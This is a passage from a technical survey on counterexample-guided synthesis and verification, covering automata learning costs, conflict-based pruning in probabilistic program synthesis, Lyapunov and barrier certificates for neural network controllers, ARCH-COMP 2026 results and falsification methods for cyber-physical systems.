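| Only those smaller than an allowed behaviour already seen | Gains some classes and loses others | Learns fewer classes |

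The gain in the last row comes mainly from using the checker as extra memory and has little to do with diagnosis. A learner with limited memory discards most of the allowed behaviours it receives. It can work out how large they were by submitting behaviours known to be forbidden and observing when the checker stops reporting them. It wouldn't need to do this if it had stored the largest allowed behaviour.

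### Why the theorem does not settle the question of speed

These results concern what a loop can eventually learn and place no limit on the number of rounds. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* lists learners with limited computing time among its open problems.

Learning from minimal counterexamples can be the fastest option or the slowest. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and must brake whenever the obstacle is 25 metres away or less. The learner proposes a braking distance in whole metres, starting at zero, and raises it after each counterexample just enough to cover that case. If the checker always returns the smallest failing distance, the learner receives 1 metre, then 2 metres, and so on for 25 rounds. If the checker returned the largest failing distance, 25 metres, the learner would need only one round.

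Now suppose the distance is fixed at 25 metres and the learner has to find the lowest speed at which the car must brake. It starts with a rule that brakes only at 41 metres per second or more. The smallest failing speed is 20, so if the checker returns that, the learner finds the threshold in one round. If the checker returns the largest failing speed each time, the learner works its way down from 40 and needs 21 rounds. The number of rounds depends on how close the counterexample is to the boundary between safe and unsafe cases, and the smallest counterexample may be the closest to that boundary or the farthest from it.

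For a finite set of candidates, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* shows that the number of examples a loop needs in the worst case is at least the teaching dimension, which is the number an ideal teacher would need to single out the hardest candidate to teach. For the braking distance it is two, because one example shows that the car must brake at 25 metres and another that it need not at 26. If instead the learner must find out which of 50 road surfaces is dangerous, and at most one is, there are 51 candidates, one for each surface and one for none. The teaching dimension is then 50, the highest possible for 51 candidates, because a teacher can prove that no surface is dangerous only by going through them all.

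The teaching dimension counts examples and ignores their length. The same paper proves that finishing with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard, by comparing the task to set cover. Each counterexample rules out some of the wrong candidates, and together they must rule out all of them. For a learner of this kind, two counterexamples are usefully different if they rule out different candidates, regardless of length.

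### Where length has a known price

Researchers in automata learning have worked out how a counterexample's length affects the work needed to learn from it. The learner's task is to reconstruct a black box that has finitely many states and responds to each input with an output. In one query, the learner resets the box, sends it a sequence of inputs and observes the outputs. The learner can also propose a complete model. If the model is wrong, a teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs for which the model predicts the wrong outputs.

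A counterexample of length m shows that the model goes wrong somewhere, but the learner still has to find where. The original algorithm, L*, needs about m queries for this. Later algorithms use binary search, which needs only about log m. *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of these, L#. It cuts the counterexample in half and looks up which state the model predicts at the cut. It then resets the box, takes a short known route to that state and sends the second half, followed by a few inputs that would reveal a difference. If the result shows that the model was already in the wrong state at the cut, the mistake is in the first half. Otherwise, the learner replaces the first half with the short route and continues with the second.

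Each of these queries can still be about m inputs long, so the total number of inputs grows with m log m. Leaving out constant factors, the costs of one counterexample are as follows:

| Cost of analysing one counterexample | m = 10 | m = 1,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with the original L* (about m) | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Queries with binary search (about log₂ m) | 4 | 10 | 2.5 times |
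| Inputs with binary search (about m log₂ m) | 33 | 9,966 | 300 times |

How much a counterexample's length matters therefore depends on what uses up the simulation budget. Analysing a counterexample a hundred times as long takes only 2.5 times as much of the budget if starting a run uses most of it, but 300 times as much if every simulated step uses a lot.

For the whole learning process, the effect on the number of queries is smaller still. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, gives a computer-checked proof that L# needs at most

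(k + 1) · n · (n + 1) + (n + 1) · ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1

queries for a black box with n states and k possible inputs, if no counterexample is longer than m. With ten inputs and ten states, the limit is 1,255 queries for m = 10 and 1,321 for m = 1,000, an increase of about 5%. Most of the queries go into telling states apart, which the learner has to do anyway. The corresponding limit on the number of inputs rises about a hundredfold, because the sequences that tell states apart can also be as long as the counterexamples they came from.

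Wissmann also proves that if the teacher only rejects wrong models and never returns a counterexample, no algorithm can learn every automaton with a polynomial number of queries. For example, a combination lock with a code of 20 binary digits needs only a couple of dozen states but has over a million possible codes. Each failed attempt rules out just one code. A counterexample to the model "this lock never opens" is the code itself, so even a long counterexample is far more useful than none.

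### The cost of finding the counterexample

These results assume a teacher that supplies counterexamples, and they don't count the work of finding them. In practice, someone has to find them by testing, which *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes as the bottleneck. When Vaandrager and colleagues counted the inputs used for testing as well as for learning, all the algorithms they compared used about the same number, apparently because most of the inputs went to testing. If so, using fewer inputs to analyze a counterexample makes little difference to the total.

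Length matters much more during the search, because the number of possible input sequences grows exponentially with it. A standard test suite takes the model to each of its states, tries every short sequence from there, and then checks which state it has reached. With ten possible inputs, there are 1,000 sequences of length three and a million of length six.

Kruger and colleagues reduce the number of inputs instead of the length. Their example is a coffee machine that takes a one-euro coin and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. One counterexample to the learner's current model is to insert two coins and press the coffee button twice. With sequences of up to three arbitrary inputs, the test suite has 112 tests. The espresso and tea buttons have no effect in the current model, and leaving them out reduces the suite to 12 tests, which still include this counterexample.

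Leaving out inputs is risky, since the real machine may respond to an input that does nothing in the model. The method therefore keeps several restricted test suites and more often chooses those that have recently found counterexamples. The gain was limited on small and medium-sized models, but the method could learn large industrial models that earlier methods could not.

Learning the whole model may also be unnecessary. In black-box checking, a model checker tests every intermediate model against the safety requirement. If it finds a violation, the learner tries the same inputs on the real system. Either the system fails too, which reveals a real fault, or it behaves differently from the model, which gives the learner a counterexample without further testing.

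Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested this on 77 models of network protocols and industrial controllers. Where it was possible to learn the full model, checking the intermediate models found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries that the full model required. For some of the larger systems, they set a limit on the total number of simulated steps. Three of these systems show how incomplete a model can be and still reveal faults:

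| System | States | Step budget | Average states in the final model | Violated requirements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1b client | 387 | 1,000,000 | 17 | 9 of 9 |
| Scandium 2.0.0 server | 1,007 | 50,000 | 46 | 9 of 10 |
| M65, an industrial controller | 3,966 | 100,000 | 29 | 5 of 5 |

Black-box checking found 94% of the violations across all 30 industrial controllers from the same competition as M65. Pellen and colleagues compared it with ordinary specification-based testing on a smaller set of systems. Black-box checking found all 27 violations in each of 50 repetitions. Ordinary testing missed eight of them in every repetition, although it ran ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries.

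A step budget favours short sequences, since 100,000 steps are enough for 10,000 sequences of ten inputs but only 100 sequences of a thousand. However, Pellen and colleagues did not vary the length of the counterexamples, so their results don't show how many steps shorter ones would have saved. The systems were also deterministic and had a finite list of inputs, which makes them much easier to model than a neural network that reads continuous sensor values.

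### When a larger counterexample rules out more

Some learners use a counterexample only to rule out candidates and never replay it, so the length of a run adds no computation. *Counterexample-Driven Synthesis for Probabilistic Program Sketches* (Češka, Hensel and colleagues, 2019) starts from a sketch, a probabilistic program with some design choices left open. Each choice has finitely many options, and settling them all gives a Markov chain that a model checker can test. If the chain breaks the requirement, the checker finds a critical subsystem and lists the choices that affect it. These choices, with their current options, form a conflict. Every candidate with the same options for those choices contains the same critical subsystem, so it fails too.

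The fewer choices a conflict contains, the more candidates it rules out. Ten choices of four options each give 1,048,576 candidates. A conflict with one choice rules out 262,144 of them, a conflict with two rules out 65,536, and a conflict with all ten rules out only the candidate the checker just tested. By ruling out whole groups this way, Češka and colleagues explored millions of designs with a few thousand checks.

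The number of states in a counterexample does not reliably indicate how many choices are in its conflict. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two choices, X and Y, and two counterexamples to the same candidate. One has three states and depends on both choices, while the other has four states but depends only on X. If each choice has four options, the three-state counterexample rules out one of the 16 candidates, and the four-state one rules out four.

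The same thing happens in the worked model, where s₀ and s₁ each offer two actions, giving four policies. A = {s₀a, s₁a} fixes both choices, so it rules out one policy. C = {s₀b, s₂a, s₃a} has one more pair, but s₂ and s₃ offer only one action each, so C depends on a single choice and rules out two policies. C therefore helps a learner that eliminates candidates more than A does, although a learner that replays failures gets more replays out of A.

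### A fast search for small conflicts

Andriushchenko and colleagues use information about the whole family of candidates to make conflicts smaller. In another of their examples, choice X decides whether the system goes from its initial state to s₁ or s₂, and the failure probability must not exceed 0.3. From s₁, the system fails directly with probability 0.6, and with probability 0.2 it moves to a state that depends on choice Y. A counterexample that includes s₁ must include all of its transitions, so the conflict contains both X and Y. But any candidate that goes to s₁ fails with probability at least 0.6, whatever Y is, and knowing this lets us remove Y from the conflict.

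To obtain such lower limits, they treat all the open choices as actions in a Markov decision process and compute the lowest failure probability that any candidate could have from each state. A greedy search then builds the conflict:

1. It starts with an empty conflict and replaces every state that depends on an open choice with a shortcut, which leads to failure with the lowest probability possible from that state.
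2. It computes the resulting probability of failure. If this exceeds the bound, the conflict is complete.
3. If not, it picks a state behind one of the shortcuts, preferring the state that depends on the fewest new choices. It adds these choices to the conflict, restores the real transitions and returns to step 2.

The search needs at most about as many model checks as there are choices. The alternative, a solver that finds the counterexample with the fewest commands, may need exponentially many. The next table compares them on the harder version of each of five problems. Conflict size is the average share of all choices that a conflict contains, so lower is better. A dash means the whole search did not finish within two hours.

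| Problem | Conflict size: fewest commands | Conflict size: greedy without limits | Conflict size: greedy with limits | Time per counterexample: fewest commands | Time per counterexample: greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.026 s | 0.001 s |
| Maze | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 2.595 s | 0.012 s |
| DPM | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.525 s | 0.006 s |
| Pole | – | 0.54 | 0.29 | – | 0.041 s |
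| Herman | – | 0.88 | 0.87 | – | 0.016 s |

On Grid, the greedy search found smaller conflicts than the exact solver, which is possible because the solver minimises the number of commands, not the number of choices. On Maze and DPM, the solver's conflicts were smaller. Maze has 20 choices with about two options each, so a typical conflict from the solver rules out roughly 20 times as many candidates as a greedy one. But the solver takes over 200 times as long to find each conflict, so the greedy search still rules out more candidates per second.

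The complete method alternates between this search and a second one, which splits the family of candidates into parts and computes tighter limits for each part. On Maze it took 9 seconds, compared with 6,069 for the earlier loop that used the exact solver. We can't attribute all of this speedup to counterexamples that need less computation, because the second search alone finished Maze in 26 seconds. On Grid, the second search alone took 540 seconds, the earlier loop took 93, and the complete method took 33.

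The largest test was a version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million candidates. In this protocol, computers in a ring flip coins until they reach a stable state, and the open choices include how biased the coins are and how each computer uses a small memory. Andriushchenko and colleagues set the permitted average number of rounds just below the best achievable value, so the method had to rule out every candidate. It did so in 13.4 minutes with 14,280 candidate checks, eliminating about 217 candidates per check on average. Testing the candidates one by one would have taken more than 27 hours, and the second search alone took 47. Finding the best candidate took 16.8 minutes, and finding one within 5% of the best took 5.1 minutes.

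This kind of pruning needs a finite list of separate choices, so it suits controllers that are small programs, tables or finite-state machines. A neural network's action in one state depends on thousands of continuous weights at once, and a failure usually can't be traced to a few settings that other failing networks share.

### Small problems as a source of counterexamples

If a controller is meant to work on problems of any size, the problem instance itself can be small. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, study policies of this kind for planning problems. One of their examples is a robot arm that has to clear everything off a particular block. The policy uses two facts about the current state: whether the arm is holding a block, and the number n of blocks above the target. It has two rules:

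- If the arm is empty and n is greater than zero, pick up a block from above the target.
- If the arm is holding a block, put it down somewhere that leaves n unchanged.

These rules work for any number of blocks. Suppose a learner proposes a looser second rule that lets the arm put the block down anywhere. The arm can then lift a block off the target, put it back and repeat forever. This failure shows up with only two blocks, and the same loop is possible in every larger instance that has a block on top of the target.

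Small instances take little computation to check because the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can be arranged into towers in 13 ways, five in 501, and ten in about 59 million. With three blocks, a checker can go through every state and look for the three ways the policy can fail: it has no rule for a state, it reaches a dead end, or it loops. The same check is a large computation with ten blocks.

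Earlier methods for learning these policies depended on small instances. They gave a solver the full state space of each training problem and a pool of possible features, such as n, and used the solver to find the simplest policy that solved every training problem. This limited them to a few hundred states and features. A simple policy that solves the small problems often solves the large ones too, but someone has to confirm this by analysing its rules.

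Bonet and Geffner's method can handle millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features. A planner supplies examples of good moves, and a fast approximate algorithm picks features that separate the good moves from the bad ones. An outer loop keeps changing the two sets of moves until the policy always has a rule to follow and avoids dead ends. The form of the rules prevents endless loops in instances of every size. Whether the policy always has a rule to follow and avoids dead ends depends on which states it can reach, and a larger instance may contain states with no counterpart in a smaller one.

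A fixed limit on instance size, like a fixed limit on the length of a run, can hide failures. If a policy for a warehouse robot fails only when four robots meet at a junction, no test with three robots can reveal it. A learner can instead start with the smallest instances and move to larger ones whenever the checker finds no more failures. It then handles the failures that need little computation first, and uses more only for faults that need a large instance to appear.

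## Counterexamples to safety and stability proofs of neural network controllers

A checker can go through all 13 arrangements of three blocks, but the states of a car or an aircraft form a continuum. A proof about every run of such a system can use a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets certain conditions everywhere. Each condition applies to a single state, so a counterexample is a state where a condition fails. Testing one takes a single evaluation of the model's equations instead of a simulated run. V is usually a second neural network trained alongside the controller.

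### Conditions on a single state

A Lyapunov function proves stability, which means that runs converge to a target state, here 0. If ẋ = f(x) describes how the state changes once the controller is in place, the conditions are

V(0) = 0, and for every other x, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

The last expression, V̇ for short, is the rate at which V changes along a run, so V behaves like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. The conditions prove convergence only on a set that runs can't leave. Runs can't leave a set of the form V(x) ≤ c if it lies well inside the region where the conditions hold, because V can't rise above c along a run that starts in the set. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which runs converge, and V(x) ≤ c is the part of it that V certifies.

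A barrier function proves safety. It takes low values in the starting states and high values in the unsafe ones, and no run can cross from low to high. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas for a spacecraft that has to dock with another one without going too fast. Their conditions use two levels, β and a higher one, α:

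- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε in every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, where x′ is the next state.

Along a run, V starts at or below β and falls by at least ε at each step, so it never reaches α. If V has a lower limit, the run must eventually reach the goal. With the values that Mandal and colleagues use, β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, a certificate that never drops below 0 guarantees docking only within ten million steps. In simulation, most of the controllers they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps.

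We can check a Lyapunov condition by hand for a state that drifts away from 0 on its own, according to ẋ = x + u. The controller's push u can't exceed 1 in either direction. Let u = −tanh(2x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1, and let V(x) = x². Then

V̇ = 2x · (x − tanh(2x))

At x = 0.5, this is −0.26, so the condition holds. At x = 1, it is 2 × (1 − 0.964) = 0.07, so x = 1 is a counterexample. The controller itself fails there, because the state drifts further away. Retraining can't fix this, since even the maximum push would only hold the state in place. The only remedy is to leave x = 1 out of the certified region.

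Now suppose the learner keeps the controller but proposes V(x) = x²(1 − x). At x = 0.8, the state moves towards 0 at a rate of 0.12, as it should. But V has a slope of −0.32 there, so it rises as the state moves inwards, and V̇ = (−0.32) × (−0.12) ≈ 0.04. This counterexample refutes only the certificate. A checker reports both counterexamples as states where V̇ is positive, so the loop retrains both networks together, with a penalty that is zero where the condition holds and grows with the size of the violation.

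### Three ways to search for a violation

Gradient ascent takes a random state and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the violation worse, without leaving the domain. It is fast, but the result depends on where it starts. In the example with V(x) = x², a search between −1 and 1 that starts at 0.8 climbs to 1 and finds the violation. A search that starts at 0.5 climbs towards 0, where V̇ is zero, and finds nothing. The dividing point is at about 0.6, so about 60% of random starts miss the violation. Even if many searches from different starts find no violation, one may still exist.

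A complete solver finds a violation whenever one exists. Mandal and colleagues use Marabou, which searches through the on-off patterns of a network's ReLU neurons and rules out many patterns at once. The network is linear within each pattern, and the rest of the problem has to be linear too. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear but its speed limit isn't, so Mandal and colleagues replace the limit with a conservative linear approximation. They also keep the networks very small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons for the controller and two of 30 for the certificate.

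The remaining approach is to split the domain into pieces and bound V̇ on each. The solver dReal does this with interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each part of a formula separately. Between x = 0.4 and 0.6, tanh(2x) is at least 0.66, so x − tanh(2x) is at most 0.6 − 0.66 = −0.06, and V̇ is negative on the whole piece. Between 0.2 and 0.4, tanh(2x) is at least 0.38, so the bound is 0.4 − 0.38 = 0.02. This is inconclusive, although V̇ is negative on this whole piece too. Cutting the piece in half at 0.3 gives bounds of −0.08 and −0.14, which prove that V̇ is negative on both halves.

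However, splitting never works right next to 0. Between 0 and h, the bound is h − 0 = h, which is positive no matter how small h is. Methods of this kind therefore have to handle a small area around the target separately. Mandal and colleagues avoid the problem because their goal is a square with sides of 0.7 metres, and V doesn't have to decrease inside it.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, treat a small ball separately and prove convergence inside it by approximating the system with a linear one. The ball's radius must be below a threshold that depends on how strongly the equations curve inside the ball. They estimate this curvature from the highest value at sampled points, which can be lower than the true maximum, so this part is not a strict proof. In one of their examples, the radius is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.0617, so the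 argument fails if the true curvature is more than 1.54 times the estimate.

### What goes back into the training set

Marabou returns one state as a counterexample. Mandal and colleagues add that state to the training data along with random points close to it, so that the networks learn to behave smoothly in the whole neighbourhood instead of fitting one point. For the same reason, they retrain with a learning rate 50 times lower than the initial one.

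These extra points are near-copies. Most near-copies added very little in the counting program of Batz and colleagues, because the learner had to satisfy every constraint exactly. A neural network, however, can correct its output at one state and stay wrong a short distance away, and nearby points help prevent that. This is a plausible reason to want similar counterexamples, but Mandal and colleagues don't report a run without the extra points, so we can't tell how much they help.

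Gradient search returns many states at once. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collect these states in a store of limited size and, after each round, keep only those that violate the condition most. This rule does not require the states to be far apart, so nearly identical states from one region could fill the store and displace milder violations elsewhere.

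Hu and colleagues describe three generators of counterexamples:

- Gradient search takes 60 steps of 0.04 in each coordinate, enough to cross the whole domain, which they scale to run from −1 to 1.
- A generative network learns to turn random numbers directly into states with a large violation.
- A particle swarm moves a set of states around the domain, pulling each one towards the worst violation it has found itself and the worst that any of them has found. It needs no gradients, so it still works where the gradient is close to zero.

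Users can combine the generators as they like. When these searches find no more counterexamples, dReal checks the whole domain outside the ball. If it can't determine whether the condition holds on a piece of the domain that has shrunk below its precision limit, it returns the piece as a violation, which may be a false alarm. Hu and colleagues sample points around the piece and keep those that violate the condition or satisfy it by less than a set margin.

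Combining generators might produce more varied counterexamples, but Hu and colleagues don't compare the three. Two of their examples, a chaotic system and an inverted pendulum, use only gradient search. The third, an iron ball held up by a magnet, adds the swarm, and no example uses the generative network. All three generators also maximise the same penalty, differing only in how they search. The choice of starting points is a more direct source of variety. Hu and colleagues spread 70% of them over the domain and place 30% near the edge of the excluded ball, where dReal most often fails.

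Hu and colleagues fit a model to only 50 to 300 measurements of the real system and then find every counterexample in that model. This works only if the user can list in advance all the terms that might appear in the equations. If the measurements are noisy, the certificate must hold for every model that fits them. More data can then make the proof harder, because the bound on the total noise grows with the number of measurements. For the pendulum, they could still find a proof with 1,000 measurements. Their systems have only two or three state variables.

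### Removing counterexamples by design

Mandal and colleagues fixed some of the certificate's values in advance so that fewer conditions can fail. Their filtered certificate returns a high constant in unsafe states and a low one in the goal, and uses the neural network only for the states in between. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so it can't produce counterexamples.

They tested this on squares of starting positions around the target, with five attempts per square and a limit of 12 hours. Without the filter, one of 25 attempts succeeded, on the smallest square, which reaches 1 metre from the target in each direction. With the filter, all five attempts succeeded on the 2-metre square and two of five on the 3-metre square, but none succeeded on larger squares.

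To go further, they train a chain of controllers, in which each controller after the first only has to bring the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous one. A chain of five covered the 11-metre square after 5.7 hours of computing. This counts only the fastest of the five attempts at each stage, so the total computing time was considerably higher.

The loop needed few rounds, averaging 2.4 to 4.8 for the different squares and chains, and no successful attempt took more than ten. Each round is slow, however (roughly 24 minutes for the 2-metre square), because it includes both training until the penalty reaches zero and a complete search for violations. A more informative counterexample that eliminated one round would therefore save a lot of computing time, but Mandal and colleagues didn't test different ways of choosing counterexamples.

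### Starting the loop from a controller that mostly works

Li and colleagues train in two stages and start the counterexample loop only in the second. The first stage uses Zubov's result describing a function that stays below 1 inside the true region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. They train V to resemble this function, so V's values show roughly where the region ends.

Training can then use a mix of states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region. The region needs outside states to grow, and without inside states it might collapse towards 0. Random sampling rarely gives a good mix when there are many state variables. For example, the final region for a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) fills less than 1% of the training domain.

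The domain also grows during the first stage. The method simulates runs from the current region and extends the domain to the farthest states that the converging runs reach. For the cart-pole, the range of each variable started at ±0.4 and grew to between ±3.6 and ±13.2, depending on the variable.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The table gives the share of training attempts that passed each test. The first two result columns cover both the cart-pole and a quadrotor with six state variables, and the last covers only the cart-pole.

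| Training | All sampled runs converge | Gradient search finds no violation | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, with random samples in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The counterexample loop fails completely if it starts from a poor controller. Li and colleagues say this is because training can't easily remove such a controller's counterexamples, so they accumulate until training breaks down. The experiment confirms the failure but not this explanation, because it reports success rates but not the number of counterexamples.

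Controllers that had completed only the first stage brought every sampled run to the target, but gradient search always found a state where V rises. A run can pass through a small area where V rises and still converge, so these counterexamples are mainly evidence against the proof. Simulated runs can't replace the second stage, because no number of successful runs would have revealed these counterexamples.

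The last row changes only which states the first stage trains on, and the result goes from complete success to complete failure. This is strong evidence that the training states need to cover both sides of the region's edge. However, these are ordinary training states rather than counterexamples, so the result doesn't show whether varied counterexamples help in the second stage.

### Shrinking the claim to exclude what remains

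Even after the second stage, V can still rise in tiny areas, and the smaller the area, the more likely a search is to miss it. Li and colleagues therefore allow some violations to remain. They prove that V falls wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that no run can leave the domain from within V(x) ≤ c₂. So every run that starts with V at or below c₂ reaches the inner core, where V is at most c₁, and stays there. How runs move within the core remains open.

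They check this with the verifier α,β-CROWN, which they extended to compute tight bounds on V̇. While it splits the domain, the program also searches the piece with the worst bound for a counterexample. When it finds one, it moves the nearer level just past it. For example, if the levels are c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99, a counterexample with V = 0.012 raises c₁ to slightly above 0.012, and one with V = 0.985 lowers c₂ to slightly below 0.985. The band only shrinks, so pieces already verified stay verified. Earlier methods had to repeat the whole check for each new pair of levels.

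The program can only exclude whole levels of V, so how much of the band it loses by excluding a violation depends on the violation's value of V and hardly at all on its volume. Excluding a tiny violation with V = 0.5 would remove about half of the band. The method works well if the remaining violations lie near the core or the outer edge, where Li and colleagues expect to find them.

For the systems with two or four state variables, the core took up at most 0.08% of the certified region. For those with six, none of 50 million random samples landed in the core, so Li and colleagues report its share as 0%. But volume is a misleading measure of size when there are six variables. A core 5% as wide as the region in every direction would take up 0.05⁶ of the region's volume, about 16 billionths, so 50 million samples would hit it less than once on average.

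### How far the proofs reach

Li and colleagues trained each system five times, and every run passed the check listed in the table. The table compares the volume of the resulting region with the largest average volume among the three earlier methods they tested.

| System | State variables | Largest earlier volume | New volume | Strongest check passed | Time for formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
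| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Formal proof | 4 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Formal proof | 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Gradient search | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | Gradient search | – |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs | – |

The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, or about seven times the width in each of the six dimensions. The earlier methods used discrete time steps and trained on a fixed domain, so part of the gain comes from letting the domain grow.

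The evidence weakens as the number of variables rises. On systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, which took almost 11 hours for the Van der Pol oscillator. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no result. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN could verify only the band where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This result proves that V stays at or below 0.2 in runs that start there, but not that those runs converge.

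For the 3D quadrotor, longer gradient searches kept finding counterexamples even after a long second stage. The claim that the controller works on this system is based on more than a million sampled runs, all of which converged. If the samples are independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, but only for starting states drawn the same way.

The counterexample stage also takes up a larger share of training time on larger systems. It accounted for 3–16% on systems with two variables, 42% on the cart-pole and 59–68% on systems with six variables. It took longest on the ducted fan and the planar quadrotor, averaging about 3.4 and 3.3 hours. The time varied most on the planar quadrotor, with a standard deviation of two hours.

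### The 2026 competition results

The yearly ARCH competition compares verification tools on shared problems and has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, from four tools and 12 benchmarks. The tools compute a set that contains every state the system can reach within a time limit, and they don't use certificates. A counterexample here is a run that breaks the requirement.

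Some benchmarks include several versions, with different controllers or starting conditions. The three tools that attempted most of them had the following results:

| Tool | Versions verified | Versions refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs, for a cart-pole, covers a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specifies. The fourth tool, immrax, attempted only six versions and modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This can change the result, since a pendulum controller that the other three tools verified fails when modeled this way.

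The outcomes on the same benchmarks were almost the same as in 2025, and the main improvement was that JuliaReach ran faster. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. How a controller was trained can matter as much as its size. On a navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training, but 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

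Tracking reachable states can handle more variables than certificates can, but it proves less. CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33 seconds, whereas Li and colleagues couldn't verify a certificate for their quadrotor. CORA's proof covers five seconds of flight from a small box of starting states, while a certificate would cover all future time and a much larger region.

The certificates did better on spacecraft docking. Mandal and colleagues solved a version of this task, but no tool has verified the competition's version. CORA's computed set grows uncontrollably, and JuliaReach succeeds only if the range of starting speeds is halved. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, which Mandal and colleagues had replaced with a linear one. The competition's version is also harder because its controller has two 256-neuron layers and its starting positions are at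 least 70 metres away in each direction.

One failing run is enough to refute a controller, so the competition gives no incentive to search for a second or a different one. For a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both refuted the controller with a run from the same corner of the starting region, where all four variables have their highest values.

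## Finding varied failures in a simulator with a limited number of runs

Certificates and reachable sets require equations for the whole system. A falsifier needs only a simulator that takes an input, such as a starting position or a sequence of gusts, and returns the resulting run, but each input it tries uses up one of a limited number of runs. Recording only whether each run failed would give the search no guidance until the first failure, so falsifiers score each run by how close it came to failing.

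### The violation score

The violation score, known in the literature as robustness, is positive if a run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. For a limit such as "the speed stays below 120", the score at one moment is 120 minus the speed. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the usual rules for combining such scores:

- For "always", take the lowest score over time.
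- For "at some point", take the highest score over time.
- For "both A and B", take the lower of the two scores.
- For "not A", reverse the sign.

One of the systems that Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, test is a simulated car. It must always keep its heading within 90° of the road's direction and its front within 2 metres of the centreline. A short run might look like this:

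| Time step | Heading | Distance from centreline | Heading margin | Distance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 0.4 m | 80 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50° | 1.1 m | 40 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80° | 1.5 m | 10 | 0.5 |

The lowest margins are 10 for the heading and 0.5 for the distance, so the score is 0.5 and the run is safe. If the car had ended 2.2 metres from the centreline, the score would have been −0.2.

The score compares degrees with metres, so it depends on the units. In radians, the final heading margin is 0.17 instead of 10, and the same run scores 0.17. A search that lowers the score would then turn the car further, whereas with degrees it would push the car off the road.

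Simulated annealing is one of the simplest ways to lower the score. It makes a small random change to the input, runs the simulator and keeps the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases during the search. A rise of 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T = 0.1, but less than 1% when T = 0.02. The search can escape a shallow dip in the score early on, but later it almost always moves downwards.

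### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses extra computing time to reduce the number of simulations. After each run, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried input and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates an input whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. Suppose a score below zero is a failure, and the model predicts 0.3 for one input, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.6 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has the lower prediction but almost no chance of failing, because zero is six standard deviations away. The second has a 7% chance of failing, so it is the better one to simulate.

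*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of this type from the falsification toolbox PSY-TaLiRo. The first, ConBO-LS, searches for violations of all of a system's requirements at once. When it finds a violation, it drops that requirement and continues with the rest, so 1,500 simulations can cover as many as ten requirements. This provides a basic form of variety because the search doesn't look for a second violation of the same requirement.

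The second method, Part-X, divides the input space into parts and fits a separate model to each. It also estimates what share of all inputs fail. For a limit on a car's engine speed, its 95% confidence interval was 9.5% to 18%. Such estimates need checking. Another requirement is that the car stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With one type of input, Part-X found a violation in all ten attempts, yet both ends of its confidence interval were zero. Random search needed an average of 74 simulations to find a violation, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail.

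### Searching a cheap stand-in

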